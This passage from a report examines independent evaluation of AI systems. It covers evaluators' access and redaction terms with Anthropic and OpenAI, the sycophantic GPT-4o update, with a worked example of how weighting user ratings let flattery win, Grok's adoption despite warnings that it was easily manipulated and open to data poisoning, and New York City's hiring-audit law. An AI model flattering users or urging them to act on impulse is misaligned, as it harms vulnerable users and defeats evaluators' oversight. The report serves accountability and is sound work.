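METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for this work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an earlier METR assignment at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, in which the company supplied only free use of its models. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to turn down a developer's money, which removes one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat.

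Other evaluators are less detached. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, though it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, neither of which exists yet. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and notes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

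An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the company for access. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, though it screens them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. They plan to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce could lose that work if the first one goes badly. Its main protection is the right to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

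A company can also choose not to use a particular tester. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Nobody has the power to assign testers to AI labs at random, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants.

### Control over what the public reads

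In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work.

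The fear is plausible because METR works with both companies. Anthropic keeps its METR team separate from the rest of METR for this reason. But another person told Reuters that an outsider may need the same facts to judge a model's risk that a lab regards as crucial intellectual property.

On 20 October METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's August risk report. It had agreed to do the review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it or cut any passage. Anthropic cut nothing, according to 春夏冬, although the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk. METR had seen a private version of the report, with examples of worrying behaviour that the public version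 left out. These examples led METR to judge some risks to be higher, and Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker, than a reader of the public version would.

Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR disclosed that this time Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

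So Anthropic left the critical review alone and heavily cut a study whose overall conclusions it broadly accepted. This fits its explanation that it was protecting information that could help competitors, and gives no sign that it was hiding bad news. METR was also free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

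Whatever the reason for the cuts, readers can see METR's conclusion and a description of what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning behind the conclusion. A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf to give the committee the full text and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

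Under the October terms, Anthropic can remove only information in categories agreed beforehand. This is narrower than "any non-public information", but Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into an agreed category. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's agreements contain similar safeguards and some tighter limits. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a month, and no document recorded this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

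Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model, so the public will read only about models already on the market. Apollo had argued that evaluators should work inside the labs because some of the worst risks may come from models used only internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can raise problems with the company.

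## Two decisions taken despite testers' warnings

A tester can find a problem and still have no say in what the client does about it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite doubts among some of its own testers. In February 2026 the US Defense Department agreed to use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified systems, although officials in several parts of the government had warned about its safety.

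### The tests behind the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the main language model in ChatGPT at the time. The April update made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company accepts that this behaviour can raise safety concerns, for example about mental health.

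OpenAI lists the kinds of test it used at that time before releasing an update:

| Test | What it covered | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Not formally |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in conversation | Not formally |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
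| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe harm such as cyberattacks, for the most advanced models or risky new features | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations |
| Tests for invented facts and deception | How often the model misbehaves in these ways | Rarely, because OpenAI used them mainly to track progress |
| A/B tests | Ratings and usage from a small number of real users | Not formally |

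None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process. It also had not asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy.

The offline scores were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

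OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem from users' reactions and internal data. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How good ratings hid the problem

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several *reward signals*, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

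An invented example shows how that can happen. A user describes a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 6. The signal based on users' ratings gives them 5 and 9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

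If ratings count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The change comes when their weight passes one-third.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this, because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose OpenAI compares the two versions over 10,000 conversations each. In 9,900, little is at stake, and approval rises from 60% to 62% because the new version is more pleasant. In the other 100, the user proposes something dangerous, such as stopping a medicine. The old version objects and 30 users approve, while the new one agrees and 80 approve. Overall approval rises from 59.7% to 62.2%. If the new version had also objected and 30 users had approved, overall approval would have been 61.7%, so the dangerous answers add half a percentage point.

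Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. Lambert argues that AI researchers tend to trust measurable scores over a gut feeling because they are used to improving such scores. Lambert thinks a training and evaluation error is the more likely cause of the model's flattery, though some respected people in the field suspect that OpenAI made it flattering on purpose to keep people using it.

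The testers' doubts were also vague. Lambert notes that odd behaviour is common in models and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. If testers often have doubts about updates that turn out well, a company that cancelled every update they doubted would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed this one for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

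### What OpenAI promised to change

On 2 May OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
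- It would improve its offline and A/B tests and give expert spot checks more weight.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The company's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected feedback.

OpenAI began to report results on sycophancy in the system card it published with GPT-5 in August 2025. This fulfils part of the first promise. The second promise matters more but is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on what OpenAI does when the scores are good and the testers are uneasy. Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests may provide some evidence.

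OpenAI also got feedback unusually quickly, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many could see that it was flattering them.

### Grok's first government tests

The US government began using Grok before the tests that led to its main civilian contract. In May 2025, Reuters reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body Musk led, was analysing government data with a customised version of Grok (*Musk’s Grok AI use in US govt sparks privacy, ethics concerns*, 2025). Sources said this had bypassed standard purchasing procedures.

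In July, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social network X. The same month, the Pentagon chose xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI's contract was worth up to $200 million. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standards for systems that support critical military work.

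Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* reports that the GSA had set up a safety team that measured both performance and harm. The team planned to test Grok with no *system prompt* (a set of standing instructions), then with an ordinary one, and finally with one designed to make it misbehave. A safety board would then judge the results.

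The design was sensible because Grok's July posts had followed a change to its system prompt, which told it to "not shy away" from certain claims. Testing under the three conditions could help separate faults in the model from faults in its instructions, but good results would not guarantee good behaviour later, since xAI could change the instructions again.

The posts apparently affected the GSA's decision at first. In August it announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but not with xAI. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that a planned deal fell through because of the antisemitic remarks. The GSA replied that it was treating all companies equally and that its evaluations followed "rigorous safety protocols".

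The GSA signed a contract with xAI for Grok on 25 September. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an unnamed GSA official says the safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July problems and looked for systematic bias. The office of the agency's chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. By this official's account, the GSA did not sign this contract against its own test results.

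Agencies could now buy Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) notes that this was the lowest price and longest term of any deal in the GSA's programme. One ordinary reason to test a product is to avoid wasting money on licences, and a price this low weakens that reason. An agency that paid $20,000 for its own test would spend nearly 48,000 times the price of the product.

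### The warnings about military use

In February 2026 xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for "all lawful purposes". Until then Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon had wanted the same terms from Anthropic, and threatened to cut ties when Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

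Four days after Axios confirmed the deal, The Wall Street Journal revealed that officials had raised concerns about Grok. Its report described three sets of warnings:

- GSA officials considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, adds that these concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the GSA.
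- The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had carried out a classified review and found security problems that other models did not have.
- The Pentagon's own head of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety, and later resigned partly because safety had become "an afterthought".

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was more vulnerable than other models to *data poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model depends on. The GSA's warnings came before the Pentagon's approval, according to *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has repeatedly asked the government to stop using Grok.

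The GSA's warnings do not necessarily contradict its decision to clear Grok 4 in September. A model could be safe enough to draft routine documents and still be too vulnerable to manipulation for military intelligence work.

In a 15 March letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked what the department had done about the GSA's and NSA's concerns, and whether it had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, as it typically does with other purchases. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the deal, and her question does not show that the department skipped its tests.

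The Pentagon went ahead. In May xAI became one of seven companies with AI on its classified networks. On 31 August the department announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million military and civilian staff. Asked about the expansion, an official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy tools faster than its adversaries could adapt. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* quotes a promise of "immediate productivity gains" from Grok. (Axios had reported in February that Grok was already on the military's unclassified systems, but Vincent's account of the portal's launch is more detailed.)

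The department had cleared Grok on one relevant check, "Impact Level 5", a security standard for systems that store sensitive but unclassified data. That standard concerns the environment in which a company hosts the data and does not address the GSA's worry that a user could use prompts to make the model misbehave.

Better performance doesn't explain the Pentagon's choice either. Wilkins quotes Gregory Allen, an AI adviser at a Washington think tank, who doubted that Grok matched Claude in the abilities that matter to the military. The Pentagon was looking for a supplier that would accept its terms, and officials said they wanted to avoid depending on a single company. Those aims could outweigh a poor result on tests of performance or of safety and ethics.

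### Little use outside the Pentagon

Civilian agencies made little use of the 42-cent offer for Grok. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined official records of more than 400 AI uses that named a supplier. Only three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's. The records leave out the Pentagon, and many entries don't name the product.

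One of the Grok projects was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Staff there used Grok to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) points out that the Energy Department still listed the project's pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". Branch, who works for Public Citizen, takes this to mean that staff were using Grok before the risk review was complete. However, the department had classed the project as a limited test or pilot, and agencies run pilots partly to find problems.

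In April 2026 xAI also lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. Those requirements could have concerned performance, security or harm to veterans.

### What federal buyers must ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memos require agencies to test AI before deployment, monitor it continuously and stop using a "high-impact" system if they cannot reduce its risks. One of them, M-25-22, also requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI.

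On 11 December 2025, OMB issued another memo, M-26-04, specifically for language models. It requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The supplier must explain what the product should not be used for, provide documents such as a model card, and give users a way to report bad answers.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that this lets suppliers evaluate themselves. A supplier can offer its own benchmark scores, and the memo does not repeat the requirement for independent evaluation. It also sets no minimum level of detail for the documents, so a supplier could hand over a model card like Grok 4.1's, which according to Hickok does not contain the word "bias". Users' complaints usually go to the supplier, so the agency may never hear of them.

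Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has campaigned against the government's use of Grok, so this is a critic's reading. Despite the omission, nothing in Hickok's account suggests that M-26-04, which complements the April memo, forbids an agency to run its own tests. But an agency short of time or staff can accept the supplier's scores and still have the paperwork it needs.

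The memo also left a gap for existing contracts, which agencies had to modify only "to the extent practicable". xAI's contract dated from September and had 15 months left to run.

The memo is also mainly about political and factual bias. It follows a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". A supplier could show that its model is politically neutral without measuring whether a tool built on it selects women less often than men.

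The GSA went further in a contract clause that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the government reserves the right to test a supplier's language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report any material change that makes the model's answers more biased, weakens its safeguards or significantly worsens its performance. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

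These powers would let an agency act on warnings like those about Grok, but it must choose to use them. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, suppliers must provide their documents and testing methods on "unbiased AI principles" only if the government asks. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the vague phrase about ideological content to reject models whose answers they dislike.

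The GSA also offers to do the testing for other agencies through USAi, a shared platform where they can try several companies' models. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer of the GSA describes buying and testing as the "boring work" that it does for them. Testing carefully once for 50 agencies makes more sense than having each agency rush its own test. But the GSA cannot know everything that each agency's users will ask, just as a model's developer could not predict the calls to the teenagers' helpline.

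### A missing test and an overridden one

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. If it had measured this and set a limit, the people deciding on the launch would have had a bad score to weigh against the good ones. They might still have released the update, but they could not have treated the problem as a matter of taste. Its promise to add such a test therefore addressed the failure, but only for a kind of harm that OpenAI now knew about.

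The government already had findings about Grok's weaknesses, some from inside the Defense Department. More tests of the same kind would probably have changed little. It would have been more effective to require that a bad result delay deployment until somebody fixed the problem or justified the risk in writing. By the earlier formula, even an accurate test is worth nothing to the client if it cannot change the decision.

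The Pentagon may have had good answers to the warnings. It may have restricted what Grok could do, or judged the risk worth taking to avoid losing AI on classified systems altogether. Outsiders cannot tell, because the NSA's review is classified and much of the account comes from unnamed officials. They will also find it harder to notice mistakes than ChatGPT's users did, because few people can see what a chatbot does on a classified network.

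Neither case shows how often organisations override their testers. Journalists and senators take an interest when a product goes wrong or a deal is controversial, but the public usually hears nothing when testers persuade a company to cancel a launch. The two known failures could come from 20 decisions or from 20,000. Even in Grok's case, some decisions went the other way. The GSA reportedly dropped its first deal after the antisemitic posts, and Veterans Affairs turned xAI down.

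OpenAI and the Pentagon are also far from typical. An ordinary employer buying a CV tool has no team of expert testers to warn it about the tool, and no intelligence agency to review it. To estimate how often organisations go ahead despite warnings, a researcher would need the records of every purchase or launch at a group of organisations over several years, including those that testers stopped.

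## New York City's required bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since 5 July 2023, employers in the city that rely heavily on a hiring tool have had to commission a test of the tool's fairness.

### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a specific job, or employees up for promotion. It applies at every stage of hiring, including the first screening, but not when an employer searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply.

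The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

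The employer is responsible for having the audit done each year. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the department says the software's vendor has no such duty but may commission an audit and share it with customers. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors don't need the city's approval, and the client still chooses and pays them, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment.

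For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish the rates and ratios on its website, along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

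An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require the employer to repair or abandon a biased tool, so a bad audit result carries no penalty under this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The CV tool under the law

The employer in the invented example could therefore comply by publishing its impact ratio of 0.70. It could also comply without publishing that figure, or avoid the audit.

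Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total score, with 40% from an automated tool, 30% from a recruiter's assessment and 30% from a skills test. The law applies because the tool has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the tool no longer outweighs every other criterion and probably falls outside the law, although it scores women the same way as before.

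An employer can legally rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose it uses the tool for a year with the same results as in the trial. Nine other employers of the same size also use the tool, which selects 30% of both men and women for them. The pooled ratio is 0.97.

Using the median can also hide a problem. Suppose men are only slightly more likely than women to score above the median but get most of the highest scores. An employer that interviews only the top 100 applicants will select women at half the rate for men, even though the required calculation gives a ratio of 0.92.

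| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer's selections | 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 |
| Selections by all ten employers | 1,800 of 6,000 | 1,164 of 4,000 | 0.97 |
| Scores above the median | 310 of 600 | 190 of 400 | 0.92 |
| Scores in the top 100 | 75 of 600 | 25 of 400 | 0.50 |

Pooling probably affects real audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue's tools, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found many identical figures in them. They think the reports probably drew on the same analyses but couldn't confirm why the figures matched. A reader usually can't tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit.

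### The search for audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an applicant could find an audit. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its profiles on two job sites.

They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the result is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

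Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, so the 5% that published an audit is not a compliance rate. The compliance rate would be 100% if only the 14 employers that published audits used such a tool, but 10% if 140 employers did. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law never applied.

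The non-profit Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check for mistakes, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every published audit. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and software vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

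### What the published audits contain

The two studies seem to disagree about how common low impact ratios are, but much of the difference arises because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, one for each sex, each race and each combination of the two. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 38% of audits would contain at least one. The second study also covered a longer period and more tools.

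Low ratios for very small groups mean little. In one of the city's examples, selecting one more of 17 Native American women would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone, so the CV tool's 0.70 would stand out among the published results.

Missing data make the good results uncertain too. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

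lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose the CV tool had also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. The rate for women could then be from 16.8% (84 ÷ 500) to 36.8% (184 ÷ 500). With the rate for men held at 30%, the impact ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.23. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, 28% would be.

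Some audits don't measure how a tool treats real applicants. The law allows made-up test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, somebody had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 about how such problems arise (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Vendors often resisted handing over data, and some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said some guessed them from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. Another interviewee said a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". The interviewees had a business interest in more and better-paid audits, but they were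 also describing weaknesses in their own product.

### Enforcement and the city's reply

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a December 2025 report, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

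The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the choice of data. The companies came from lists that the Cornell and ACLU researchers had compiled, so all of them had published something, and the comparison does not show how many other employers should have done so.

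Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the department's defence. It said that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had identified. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

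The department is right that nobody has demonstrated widespread violations, but its own checks were unlikely to find them. Applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to software, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law.

The department's enforcement became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had worked on discrimination by AI at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases over hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegally, but none over bias audits. One employment agency faced a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties.

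New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties under Local Law 144. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still listed the yearly audit, the published summary and the notice to applicants among those duties, and warned employers not to assume that little enforcement activity means low risk.

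### Why so few audits appeared

Many employers decided that the law did not apply to them. This explanation has the most direct support, since 23 of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports said so. Groves and colleagues' interviewees also complained that the law's definition left "huge loopholes", and those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. But 365 employers did not reply, and the replies do not show which employers were right about being exempt. An employer might have said so because it used no such tool, gave the tool little weight or misunderstood the law. Some told applicants that they did not rely solely on AI, which isn't enough for an exemption.

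Other employers may have known that the law applied but never commissioned an audit. Few would admit this to a researcher, so the evidence is indirect. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13. The employers and vendors behind the other 12 may have missed the deadline, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere hard to find.

According to several auditors, a third group paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. A published ratio of 0.70 could help rejected applicants sue, which is a clear enough motive for withholding an audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. If so, nine low ratios in 386 is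 suspiciously few. Still, the 53% figure shows that plenty of employers and vendors do publish low ratios.

Weak enforcement made all these choices cheaper. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the highest rate. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented price), the fine alone justifies buying one when the chance of having to pay it in full exceeds 3.7%:

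$20,000 ÷ $547,500 = 3.7%

As of early 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. An employer could reasonably have estimated its chance of a fine at well below 3.7%, even before considering the risk that publication would attract a lawsuit.

The evidence shows that some employers considered themselves exempt, some probably withheld audits, and enforcement was weak. It cannot show how many employers fall into each group, because outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that skipped the audit or hid the result. The city could distinguish them by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to register it and either file an audit or explain why it is exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend registering audits before use and creating a central public archive. Wright and colleagues would also define covered tools by what they produce, such as a score or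 ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives that output.

### The employers' objections

Employers have reasons to dislike the law besides wanting to hide bad results. They must produce an audit of software they did not build, often with data the vendor controls. The city put the duty on them largely because it has authority over local employers but little over vendors based elsewhere. The law also does not protect employers from lawsuits if they publish an honest but unfavourable result.

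Some employers stopped using their hiring tools to avoid the audits, according to Michael Schulman, a lawyer quoted in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. He feared that these clients of his would now consider a less diverse range of candidates. Private equity firms and investment banks, for example, have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth. This is one lawyer's account of clients who have an interest in lighter rules, and nobody has measured the effect.

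The objection does expose a gap in the law, which requires no figures on human decisions. An applicant who reads an audit therefore can't tell whether a person would be any fairer. In the earlier example, the recruiters and the tool both selected women at seven-tenths of the rate for men. If the employer drops the tool and returns to those recruiters, women's chances stay the same, but the employer no longer has to publish the ratio.

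### What the required audit leaves out

The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability, religion or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly all auditors tested only the required categories. A tool could reject most applicants over 50, or mark people down for employment gaps caused by illness, and still produce perfect ratios. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege age and disability discrimination, so the required audit would not have tested some of their main claims.

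The 2% rule also lets audits leave out small groups. Because of it, the audits that Wright and colleagues examined were missing a fifth of their impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous people. An employer with 10,000 applicants could omit the ratio for a group of 190, which is large enough to reveal a serious problem.

The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, so an employer could publish excellent ratios for a tool that picks applicants at random. The voluntary audit of pymetrics did not check this either.

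### Liability and disclosure in other states

Newer laws in Illinois and Connecticut give employers reasons to test hiring tools but do not require bias audits. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to notify employees when they use it for employment decisions. In June, the state postponed its detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, requires employers to describe the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Employers there cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. The Washington Legal Foundation advises employers to test for discriminatory effects even where the law does not require an audit. Neither state requires employers to publish their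 test results, so applicants may learn of them only if they sue.

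## What the EU AI Act requires to be tested

New York City prescribes one calculation for one kind of tool, whereas the EU AI Act covers many more kinds of system and harm without prescribing a particular calculation. The Act is also binding law. Regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations instead, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

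The Act uses the method of EU product-safety law, under which a provider must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendments affect which products count as high-risk, what data companies may use to look for bias, and when the duties begin (December 2027 for hiring software, August 2028 for regulated products). The articles on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and deployers' general duties did not change.

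### Two routes into the high-risk class

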